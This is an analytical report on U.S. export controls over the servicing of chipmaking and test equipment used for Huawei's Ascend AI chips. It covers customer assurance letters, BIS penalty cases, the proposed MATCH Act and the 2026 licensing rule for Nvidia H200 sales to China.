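In December 2024 BIS extended its authority to foreign-made chipmaking machines through the footnote 5 and § 734.9(k) rules, but exempted most allied suppliers from applying for licences. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) that governments on the list belong to international export control arrangements and can themselves control the important machines.

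The exemption has limits that matter for spare parts. A Dutch or Japanese company still needs a U.S. licence to send items in ECCN 3B993, a category that includes some DUV scanners, from a country outside Group A:5, such as Singapore, to a footnote 5 company. It also needs a licence to transfer these items to a footnote 5 company within China.

Suppose ASML keeps a 3B993 item in a Shanghai warehouse. If ASML sent it to China for a particular SMIC fab, moving it from the warehouse to that fab is not an in-country transfer, because the user has not changed. If ASML sent it to China for a customer outside the controls and later diverts it to a listed SMIC fab with an urgent breakdown, ASML needs a U.S. licence.

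BIS also restricted the overseas subsidiaries of American companies. McGuire says it acted after learning that toolmakers' subsidiaries were selling equipment to listed Chinese fabs that their parent companies could not supply. A U.S.-owned plant in Malaysia now needs a licence for many shipments that a Japanese-owned plant there could make without one.

BIS also published eight red flags with the 2024 rule, several of which concern maintenance. Suppliers should investigate before proceeding if:

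- a customer asks for service on a machine that probably needed a licence, from any government, and may not have had one;
- somebody has altered a machine since its export to make more advanced chips;
- a new customer has the same technical leaders as a listed company, or wants a service that the supplier designed for one;
- a fab that makes older chips is physically connected to a building that makes advanced ones.

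The first of these is a warning that servicing a machine with a doubtful licence history risks violating § 764.2(e), which prohibits dealing in items connected with a violation. BIS applied similar reasoning to Ascend chips five months later.

### What three toolmakers may do at one fab

SMIC's most advanced fab, SMIC South in Shanghai, houses China's largest 7-nanometre line, according to McGuire. If the fab asks its suppliers for help with a line that makes Ascend dies, their positions under the rules on U.S. persons and chipmaking equipment differ as follows:

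| Job | Lam Research (U.S.) | ASML (Netherlands) | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an engineer | Licence needed in almost every case, with a presumption of denial | No U.S. licence, even for American staff | No U.S. licence, even for American staff |
| Sending a part made at home | U.S. licence | No U.S. licence under the 2024 rules; a Dutch licence for some items | No U.S. licence under the 2024 rules; a Japanese licence for some items |
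| Sending software written at home | U.S. licence | No U.S. licence unless the software contains enough controlled U.S. code | No U.S. licence unless the software contains enough controlled U.S. code |
| Sending a part made in the United States | U.S. licence | U.S. licence | U.S. licence |

The restriction in the last row is a practical problem for ASML because its American subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its scanners. An ASML engineer may diagnose a faulty light source at SMIC but cannot replace it with a part made in California unless BIS agrees.

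Dutch rules cover certain immersion scanners, and Japan requires export licenses for a list of chipmaking equipment, but neither country restricts maintenance as much as the United States does. McGuire says allied countries "largely do not restrict servicing" and that their companies keep staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* likewise describes ASML and Tokyo Electron as free to maintain machines where American companies may not.

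The table leaves out the footnote 1 rule on Huawei, which has no list of exempt countries. The rule covers foreign-made items that the supplier knows Huawei's contractors will use to produce a component Huawei has ordered, such as an Ascend die. Read literally, it requires a U.S. licence for a Japanese spare part bound for a line that the supplier knows makes Ascend dies, if the part meets the test based on U.S. technology. Allied engineers still work at these fabs, which suggests that BIS has not insisted on this reading, or that suppliers avoid the parts and customers to which it would clearly apply.

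Whether a fab is listed also matters. McGuire identifies several unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei, some of them across the street from listed ones. A supplier without good information about such a fab might service it as an ordinary customer. The U.S.-person rule depends on what a fab makes, so it applies even without a listing, but American companies would first have to find out what the fab makes.

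### The machines that test the chips

A test machine sends electrical signals into a die, compares the response with the correct one and marks the die as good or bad. Companies usually test dies once while they are still on the wafer and again after packaging.

The wafer test is essential for the Ascend 910C because both of its dies must work. If 40 per cent of dies are good, two untested dies chosen at random would both work 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Huawei would waste packaging work and scarce high-bandwidth memory on the other 84 per cent. Testers also need maintenance, since a badly calibrated one can reject good chips or pass faulty ones. Each chip design needs its own test program and connecting boards.

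U.S. rules treat assembly, testing and packaging equipment more leniently than fabrication equipment. The U.S.-person rule and the advanced-fab rule in § 744.23 both exclude assembly, testing and packaging from "production" if the step does not change the chip's technology level. An American engineer can therefore maintain a Japanese test machine at a Chinese packaging plant without a licence under those two provisions, even if the dies came from an advanced fab. BIS invites companies to request an advisory opinion if they are unsure whether a step qualifies.

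Some other rules lack the back-end exclusion. In the footnote 5 rule, BIS counts testing and packaging as part of making a chip when it decides whether a machine contains a chip produced with U.S. technology. That rule also applies to testers themselves through ECCN 3B992, which covers equipment for inspecting and testing electronic components. The footnote 1 rule also lacks the exclusion, so it could cover a tester that Huawei's contractor will use on Ascend chips.

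The owner of the tester faces a more direct risk than the engineer who repairs it. GP10 applies to work on Ascend chips, which includes running them through the tester to sort them for sale. Repairing the tester is work on a different item, which may have no violation connected with it.

Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States are the main suppliers of testers for complex processors. After Huawei joined the Entity List in 2019, Teradyne told investors in its annual report that most of its products were not subject to the EAR, although some U.S.-made ones were. The footnote 1 rule changed that in August 2020, and Teradyne has since reported that the rule restricts its sales to Huawei. Advantest lists U.S.–China trade restrictions among its business risks.

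Because Advantest is Japanese, the 2024 rules give it more freedom than Teradyne to supply and support testers for listed Chinese fabs, even from a warehouse in Malaysia. Teradyne would need a licence for the same shipment. There is no documentation of which machines test Ascend chips, and no established public account of either company withdrawing service from a plant because it handled the chips. The companies' large market share makes it likely that some of their testers are used on Ascend chips.

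### Proposals to stop allied servicing

American officials first tried to persuade allies to restrict servicing. *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*, an April 2024 Tom's Hardware article on a Reuters report, describes a planned meeting at which Alan Estevez, then in charge of export policy at the Commerce Department, would ask the Dutch government to end ASML's servicing of certain machines in China. Nineteen months later, McGuire described allied servicing as largely unrestricted.

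McGuire proposed in November 2025 that BIS use GP10 instead. BIS would declare that any Chinese fab with a footnote 5 designation had probably acquired equipment, or would probably make chips, in violation of export controls. Any company in the world would then need permission to service the machines at those fabs. Countries with equivalent restrictions could be exempt.

Applying GP10 to the machines follows the reasoning of the Ascend guidance, but on weaker facts. GP10 would clearly cover an American machine that SMIC obtained through a front company. But a scanner that ASML delivered under a Dutch licence might have no unlawful history at all. If the scanner is likely to make unlawful chips, that connects the violation with the chips, and BIS would have to explain why the violation also extends to the scanner.

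In April 2026, members of Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) presented the bill as a way to close servicing loopholes and remove a disadvantage for American firms. As evidence of that disadvantage, McGuire had cited a congressional investigation, which found that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese customers that American companies could not supply, while their total sales in China grew by 50 per cent.

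Under the Senate version, as Zhang describes it:

1. The U.S. government would negotiate with allied countries for comparable restrictions.
2. After 150 days, which the government could extend by up to 90, it would decide whether the talks had succeeded.
3. If diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm U.S. national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself.
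4. Companies would need licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese fabs, and the department's policy would be to refuse them.

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the decision would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension.

The bill would also ban sales of immersion DUV scanners throughout China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, from April 2026, reports that the bill would name five restricted companies in the statute, which would prevent BIS from easing their treatment on its own. Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* identifies them as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to analysts at the broker Bernstein, cited in the same article, the bill would make it almost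 impossible to maintain existing equipment. ChinaTalk names only three companies, so the coverage may reflect different versions of the bill. Committee members have already removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) reports that neither chamber had voted on the bill by 22 July. Its supporters had by then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reports that several sources expected the bill to be included in an amendment to the defence bill. Three House committee chairmen called for this on 12 November, and Senator Ricketts's spokeswoman said on 25 November that she expected it. Congress had still not decided in early December.

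### Objections from the Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. On 18 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. A week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill.

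The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if Congress passes the bill, his government will ask the U.S. administration not to enforce it. Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that Sjoerdsma also raised the possibility of countermeasures with the European Union. The bill's supporters are unlikely to welcome the request, since they want the restrictions in statute to reduce the administration's discretion.

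ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. A ban on servicing alone would therefore cost ASML much less than the full MATCH Act, although customers may hesitate to buy a machine that nobody can maintain.

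ASML's executives argue mainly that restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but independent observers raise the same concern. IO+ reports that critics warn Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy their scanners if ASML left. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local engineers and extract the machines' data.

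This outcome is partly avoidable. ASML could not stop its Chinese employees from changing jobs, but customers can already dismantle machines they own, and a Chinese fab has less reason to protect ASML's secrets once ASML stops supporting it. Without ASML's presence, Western governments would also lose some insight into what the fabs are doing.

Compliance would also expose ASML to penalties in China. According to IO+, China issued decrees in 2026 under which a foreign firm risks severe punishment if it breaches a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. Breach of a maintenance contract is easy to prove, because the customer can show when the engineers stopped coming.

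### Chinese machines and the effect of a ban

A ban would have its greatest effect before China can replace ASML's scanners. McGuire estimated in 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres, a process from 2004. The most advanced Ascend dies use a 7-nanometre process.

Chinese companies have since begun testing a Chinese-made DUV scanner on SMIC and Huawei production lines, according to udn's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese account of a Financial Times report. The scanner comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that emerged from SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. It prints at the 28-nanometre level, and SMIC has tried to make 7-nanometre chips with it through multiple exposures.

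SMIC still relies mainly on ASML for volume production. People familiar with the project said that Chinese scanners might need several years of adjustment to be as productive as ASML's. The Yuliangsheng machine reportedly uses a lens from the German company Zeiss, perhaps bought second-hand in China. Huawei has invested in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to replace such imports. A Chinese company can therefore solve some design problems in a prototype and still depend on a foreign part that it cannot make.

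Chinese equipment is gaining market share faster elsewhere in the fab. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. These figures cover all types of tools and chips, so they probably overstate how far an advanced fab could replace its foreign machines.

Stockpiles would weaken a sales ban more than a servicing ban. One estimate puts the stock of DUV machines in Chinese fabs at 340 or more, over twice what they held when 2023 ended. CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough for three years of expansion. Stockpiled machines still need installation, calibration and replacement parts, so a servicing ban would affect them as well as the machines already running. Fabs could take parts from some machines to repair others, but this would reduce capacity.

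A servicing ban would probably reduce output and yield gradually, with the greatest losses at 7 nanometres, where repeated exposures leave the least room for error. How severe the losses became would depend on how many former ASML employees the fabs could hire and which parts they could copy. A Dutch ban would have less effect if Japan did not join it, because Chinese fabs also use Nikon scanners and Tokyo Electron equipment.

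### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range.

The reports may use different measures. Chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of TSMC dies add to its output but are not evidence of SMIC's capacity. Some estimates also count dies while others count finished chips, so the same 910C production can look twice as large in one estimate as in another.

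The 2026 plan to make 600,000 910Cs would require 1.2 million good dies. At a 40 per cent yield, or 32 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process roughly 37,500 wafers a year, or about 3,100 a month. If worse maintenance reduced the yield to 30 per cent, it would need roughly 50,000 a year. Using any remaining TSMC dies would lower both figures.

Huawei does not publish its output, so the plan is weaker evidence than a count of deliveries would be. By December 2026 SMIC was making the newer Ascend 950 on its DUV scanners, according to Hindustan Times. David Dai of Bernstein told the paper that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Huawei can still raise its output by running more wafers or improving yield, and both depend on well-maintained scanners.

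## Written guarantees from Chinese customers

A company that maintains test machines or sells spare parts in China usually cannot see which chips its customers run through the equipment, so it asks for a written promise. Suppliers use terms such as "letter of assurance" and "end-user statement" loosely, but a letter's legal effect depends on which rule, if any, requires it. The letter of assurance in § 740.6 of the EAR is a condition of a licence exception for technology. China's official end-user statement accompanies some licence applications. Suppliers also protect themselves by collecting private pledges not to use an item for Huawei, but the regulations do not mention these pledges.

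| Letter | Who signs | How long the supplier keeps it | Can it be used for a company on the Entity List? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of assurance for technology and software (§ 740.6) | The foreign importer, which must be outside China | Five years | No, unless the company's entry allows the exception; Huawei's does not |
| PRC End-User Statement (§ 748.10) | The Chinese importer and an official of China's commerce ministry | Five years | Yes, but only to support a licence application |
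| Private no-Huawei pledge | The customer | Five years, if it concerns an item subject to the EAR | No; the supplier needs a licence whatever the customer signs |

The five-year period comes from the record-keeping rules in Part 762 of the EAR. It runs from the latest of the export, any re-export or diversion the supplier knows about, and the end of the transaction. The rules cover ordinary correspondence and contracts, so a supplier has to keep private pledges too.

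### The letter of assurance for technology

Some of the technical information and software that toolmakers send to partners abroad needs a licence for national security reasons. License Exception Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR) removes that need for eligible items going to Country Group B, which includes Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea but not China. A test house in Shanghai therefore cannot receive technology under TSR, even if it signs a written guarantee. The guarantee comes instead from a recipient in a Group B country, such as a repair firm in Penang, and much of it concerns China.

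BIS's *Part 740* sets out the wording for technology. Without a licence or another exception, the importer will not:

- re-export the technology to a country in Groups D:1, E:1 or E:2, which include China, Russia and Iran, or release it to a national of one;
- send those countries a product made directly with the technology, if the United States controls that product for national security reasons;
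- send them the controlled output of a plant built with the technology.

The Penang firm breaks the first promise if it shows the material to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, even inside its own building in Malaysia.

BIS does not require the assurance to take a particular form. A letter or fax is enough, as is a clause in a licensing agreement if the promise outlasts the agreement. If the importer will not sign, the supplier has to apply for a licence and explain why it could not obtain the assurance. According to an older Commerce Department filing on OMB.report, a website that collects federal paperwork filings, an importer who signs acknowledges a duty to comply with the EAR. This would make it hard for a foreign firm to claim later that it knew nothing about U.S. law.

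Licence Exception TSR is of little use for work on AI chips. BIS does not allow it for accelerator technology sent to any company with a Chinese parent, so a Chinese-owned test house in Penang cannot receive that technology under TSR, even though Malaysia is in Group B. BIS can also withdraw any licence exception without notice.

### China's end-user statement

An exporter applying for a licence to send controlled goods to China often has to attach a document from the Chinese government. BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires one for computers of any value, for certain cameras worth more than $5,000, and for other goods on the control list if those needing a licence are worth more than $50,000 in total. An exporter may not split an order to stay below the threshold. The requirement does not apply to Hong Kong.

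The exporter asks its Chinese customer to obtain the statement from the commerce ministry. The statement identifies the importer, exporter, end user and end use, and gives the description, quantity and value of the goods. The importer signs and dates it, and a ministry official signs it and adds the ministry's seal. Nobody may alter it afterwards, so an exporter that finds a mistake has to record the correction separately. The statement remains valid until the exporter has shipped the stated quantities. In some cases, eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* allows a statement from the companies themselves instead.

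For a company on the Entity List, the end-user statement is part of the licence application and does not change the presumption of denial. It may not be required at all. For example, a $60,000 order of EAR99 parts for Huawei needs a licence only because of the Entity List, and the $50,000 threshold for requiring a statement counts only goods that need a licence because of the Commerce Control List. BIS can still ask for a statement in an individual case.

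The document also gives China's government a part in the U.S. licensing process, because the application has to wait for a Chinese ministry to sign. The same ministry warned companies in May 2025 against implementing the Ascend guidance.

The statement would not help a workshop that wants to repair an Ascend server, because the ministry cannot say whether BIS licensed the chip's production.

### The private no-Huawei pledge

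Lichtenbaum advises suppliers to obtain confirmation from customers but leaves each supplier to write its own letter. A general promise to obey all applicable export laws has little value, because a Chinese test house may believe that U.S. law does not apply to its work for Huawei. A statement that the test house does not sell to Huawei may also be true but unhelpful, since test houses often work for design or packaging companies that own the chips and sell them on.

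A more useful pledge would:

- identify the machine by serial number, along with the site and the parts or software it covers;
- name Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon and their affiliates, whether or not BIS has listed them;
- cover chips that the customer handles for other companies, as well as its own products;
- require the customer to report any change of use;
- let the supplier see test records and stop work while it looks into a discrepancy.

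Even a detailed pledge depends on what the customer knows. A test house could sign a false pledge in good faith if a front company sent it unmarked dies and it did not know they were for Huawei.

The pledge also creates a legal risk in China. A foreign company that makes a Chinese customer promise not to serve Huawei comes closer to implementing a U.S. measure than one that only asks whether licences exist. Huawei could cite the letter in a lawsuit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A supplier can reduce this risk by asking for a full description of the machine's use without naming Huawei, but it then has weaker evidence to show BIS.

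Companies normally keep these letters private, so it is hard to tell how many suppliers ask for them or whether any have done so specifically for Ascend work.

### Evidence about knowledge

A customer's written guarantee helps to show what the supplier knew, but unlike a licence, it does not make a transaction lawful. How much the guarantee matters depends on whether the relevant rule requires knowledge.

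If a supplier in Singapore sells an American-made board to a listed Huawei company, it needs a licence because of who the buyer is, and no guarantee about the end use changes that. If it sells a foreign-made board to an unlisted Chinese test house, and only the footnote 1 rule could cover the sale, BIS's authority depends on what the supplier knows about Huawei's involvement. A credible guarantee from the test house could therefore decide whether U.S. law applies.

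Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a supplier has no duty to "go behind" what a customer has told it unless there is a warning sign or the regulations specifically require it. The supplier may also repeat the customer's account in export documents. But BIS introduces this as guidance that does not change or interpret the EAR, so a supplier that follows it has a good argument against a charge of knowledge, though no guarantee that BIS will accept it.

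BIS has taken a stricter approach to banks. According to a summary by the law firm MassPoint, a bank may not rely unreasonably on a customer's claim to comply with export law, for example when the bank has reason to know that the claim is false. In the context of goods diverted to Russia, BIS also recommends that banks look at their customers' customers where appropriate. A firm that maintains a test house's equipment would need to do the same, because Huawei would probably be the test house's customer, not the firm's.

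BIS's November 2026 rule is stricter for data centres, presuming that an exporter who cannot get answers knows of a prohibited use. According to The National Law Review, BIS also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's own customer checks, including who owns the customers. A supplier to a test house does not face this presumption, but it would still struggle to explain why it went ahead after a customer refused to answer.

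### When a warning sign cancels the letter

A supplier that notices a warning sign can no longer rely on the letter alone. It has to investigate, reconsider everything it knows and decide whether the explanation is good enough. If it still has doubts, it must either drop the transaction or submit the information to BIS, usually as a licence application, and wait.

Several of the published warning signs concern customers whose promises conflict with the facts. The last column suggests evidence that might resolve the discrepancy, but only the advisory opinion comes from BIS's text.

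| The customer's promise | The fact that undermines it | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| It does not make advanced chips | It orders equipment that fabs use mainly for advanced chips | Technical evidence that its older process needs the equipment |
| It does not make advanced chips | A bridge or tunnel connects its building to an advanced fab | An advisory opinion from BIS on the fab's technology |
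| It will use the machine itself | It is a distributor with no factory, and the machine is normally customised for its user | The real user's identity, confirmed by that user |
| It owns the machine lawfully | The machine needed a licence that the customer was unlikely to get | A copy of the licence |
| It has no connection with a listed company | It wants a service that the supplier designed for one | Evidence of separate ownership, staff and customers |

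Another letter from the same customer would add little in any of these cases. The connected buildings are the clearest example, because BIS treats them as a single fab unless it has issued an opinion saying otherwise.

Suppliers cannot avoid these duties by staying ignorant. BIS warns them against having sales staff discourage customers from discussing the end use, and it treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor in enforcement. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. What a field engineer sees may therefore count as the company's knowledge, even if the compliance department has a signed letter on file and never hears about it.

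### The nearest penalty cases

BIS has announced no penalty that shows how it would treat a false pledge in Ascend servicing. The closest Ascend case involves TSMC and the Sophgo orders. It is unresolved and concerns making dies rather than servicing chips.

In the best-documented case of a false customer identity, the American company Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales of design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university is on the Entity List and bought the tools under another name. According to the Justice Department, staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and hid it from colleagues, including compliance staff. The subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use the other name in English. Cadence could not rely on the false name because its own employees knew who the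 customer was.

Other recent penalties did not involve false letters, but a letter would have done little to prevent the violations. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, used local distributors in China to supply flowmeters, controllers and other equipment for a SMIC plant. JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* puts the value of the goods at about $2.85 million. BIS alleged that Exyte's Chinese business knew the goods were for SMIC's listed Beijing company but did not realise that the distributors' deliveries needed a licence, so a truthful end-user letter would only have confirmed what the business already knew.

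BIS fined Exyte even though the company had investigated and reported itself. Arnold & Porter (2026) concludes that a company that induces a distributor or another third party to make an unlawful transfer can "cause" a violation, and so commit one itself. A maintenance firm that supplies a test house through a local agent faces the same risk.

The goods do not have to be sensitive either. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) describes a settlement with Coastal PVA Technology over its sales of uncontrolled items to listed Chinese companies.

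BIS (2026) announced the largest of these penalties, about $252 million, against Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to China. According to McBride and Dibble (2026), in *$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports*, the government used the company's emails and checklists about its overseas shipping route as evidence of conscious risk-taking. A supplier that files a no-Huawei pledge while its engineers discuss Huawei's chips by email would give investigators the same kind of evidence.

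### Ascend chips on the test floor

Suppose a Singapore company maintains an American-made tester for a Chinese-owned test house in Suzhou. BIS has not listed the test house, and the tester arrived lawfully without needing a licence. The company calibrates the tester twice a year, updates its software and supplies replacement boards. The test house signed a pledge not to use the tester or the boards on chips for Huawei. The company checked the test house's ownership, website and orders and found nothing suspicious, so it may rely on the pledge.

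During a visit, the company's engineer sees trays of packaged chips marked "Ascend 910C" beside the tester. She has not finished calibrating the machine, and would normally check her work by running a few known good chips through it. If she used the 910Cs for this, GP10 would apply directly to her. She should stop work, write down what she saw and report it that day.

From then on, BIS could treat the company as knowing what she knows. The customer may not have broken its pledge, since the trays might belong to another firm that shares the floor, but the company can no longer rely on that pledge. It should stop sending boards and software updates and ask who owns the chips and the tester. It should also ask for the tester's logs, which normally show which test programs have run.

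| What the company finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The chips belong to another firm, and the logs show that the tester never ran them | Record the evidence and resume work |
| The chips are small Ascend 310s in reused trays, and the tester ran them | Treat the pledge as broken; BIS's presumption does not cover these chips, but foreign-made boards for the job may need a licence under footnote 1 |
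| The tester ran 910C chips | Stop all work unless BIS gives permission |
| Huawei owns the tester and has lent it to the test house | Stop supplying parts and software subject to the EAR, even EAR99 items, without a licence |
| The test house will not answer | Stop work, as if the tester had run the 910Cs |

If the tester was used on 910Cs, the company could still argue that it is allowed to finish the calibration, because the tester is a separate item that reached Suzhou lawfully.

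The argument against continuing is stronger. The test house uses the tester for work that probably violates GP10, so BIS could say that the violation is connected with the tester as well as the chips. The EAR separately forbid aiding a violation, and BIS could say that keeping the tester accurate does so. A small maintenance firm would risk losing its supply of American parts and software for one customer's contract.

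The company's earlier visits are less of a concern. It relied on a specific pledge, saw no warning signs and can show its checks, so BIS would have difficulty proving that it knew about the Ascend work. That defence depends on retaining the written pledge, the visit reports and the record of what the engineer saw. It would be much weaker if an engineer had noticed similar trays a year earlier and told nobody.

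The company also has to give the test house a reason for leaving. If it cites the BIS guidance, it risks a claim under Chinese law. It would be safer to rely on a contract term that lets it stop work when a customer gives inaccurate information about a machine's use, although a Chinese court might look past the term's wording to the reason for it.

If the logs confirm that the tester ran 910Cs, the company should leave the calibration unfinished and cancel the remaining visits. The test house may offer to sign a new pledge and move the Ascend work to another machine. The company should refuse unless it can verify the move for itself, because the test house broke its first pledge.

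## Licences to sell Nvidia's H200 in China

Chinese companies need fewer Ascend chips if Washington lets them buy American ones. In August 2022 the U.S. government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting its A100 and H100 accelerators to China, and AMD said that new licence requirements blocked its MI250 (The Japan Times, 2022). Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips. After BIS blocked those sales in 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, which falls short of what training large AI models requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares H200 shipments to China as chip war lines blur*.

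In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and then allowed them, but from around August the Chinese government in effect blocked them, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments. By that autumn Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its quarterly filing (2025). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance and belongs to the same "Hopper" generation as the H100. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that he set a 25 per cent surcharge and limited sales to "approved customers".

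### The rule of January 2026

BIS put the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026. An application now gets case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, if the chip is below both of these limits:

- a TPP of 21,000;
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which measures how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory.

BIS has reason to limit memory speed as well as computing speed, because a chip running a large AI model can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. According to its published specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so the limits are just above its figures. The H200's TPP is about a third higher than that of Huawei's 910C.

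The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, for transfers within China and for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States before it can ship them to China under the policy. A Chinese buyer would need another licence to resell them, which BIS would probably refuse.

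To get case-by-case review, the applicant has to supply nine certifications:

| Subject | What the applicant certifies or supplies |
|---|---|
| U.S. sales | The number of units shipped to U.S. customers, the chip's specifications and the reason for any change to them |
| U.S. supply | Exports will not delay U.S. orders for any of its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from U.S. users |
| Cap | Exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of U.S. shipments of the same product |
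| Users and uses | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no Entity List company in the deal or with remote access |
| Customer checks | The buyer's procedures for keeping prohibited users off the chips |
| Remote users | A list of cloud customers in or owned from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran |
| Cloud services | The buyer will not pass on AI models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |
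| Physical security | A description of how the buyer protects the chips |
| Testing | An independent U.S. laboratory will review every shipment before export |

If U.S. customers have received a million H200s when Nvidia applies, the cap allows 500,000 for China and Macau in total. U.S. sales after the application date raise the cap only for later applications. BIS states the cap in units in its introduction and in combined TPP in the regulation itself. The two limits are the same unless the chips Nvidia sends to China are slower than those it sells in the United States.

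The cap also discourages Nvidia from designing another special model for China, because a chip with no U.S. customers has a limit of zero, however weak it is.

The promise about U.S. supply covers orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, not only the H200. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had a backlog of demand for its newest products. An official who wanted to refuse a licence could ask why the factory capacity used for H200s was not being used to meet that demand instead.

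#### Testing and remote users

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed against the application. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

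The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in a press release that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security", but under the regulation the laboratory checks only their technical capabilities and functions. A test can therefore confirm that a chip is an ordinary H200, but not who will use it.

BIS relies on information that the exporter collects from the Chinese buyer. Nvidia has to report the buyer's customers, screening procedures and site security. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely by any method it thinks appropriate, but it has little ability to inspect a data centre in China. It estimates 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work, or about 17 minutes per application, which suggests that it has modest expectations for the paperwork.

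### How the government collects 25 per cent

Trump imposed the 25% charge in a separate proclamation on 14 January 2026, as a tariff on certain chips entering the United States. It is not in BIS's rule, although Eastland and Ford list it among the rule's conditions in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the charge takes the form of an import tariff. The chips have to come to the United States for testing, so the government can collect the duty when they arrive. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the duty would be $7,500.

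The law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026) gives the tariff's scope. It applies to chips in either of two bands:

- a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200;
- a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits the MI325X.

The tariff exempts chips imported for U.S. data centres, start-ups, research or public bodies, among other uses. It applies to the same chips if the importer plans to send them on to a customer in any other country, so it is not formally aimed at China.

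The H20 arrangement of 2025 had a weaker legal basis. U.S. officials said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it by Nvidia's August earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

### Repairs after the sale

BIS's January rule contains nothing on repair, replacement or technical support. BIS can attach conditions to an individual licence but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot know exactly what Nvidia may do when a licensed H200 fails in a Tencent data centre, though they can draw some conclusions from the general rules.

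**Work on site.** Inspecting or repairing a lawfully exported chip generally needs no licence if the engineer brings no parts or restricted information.

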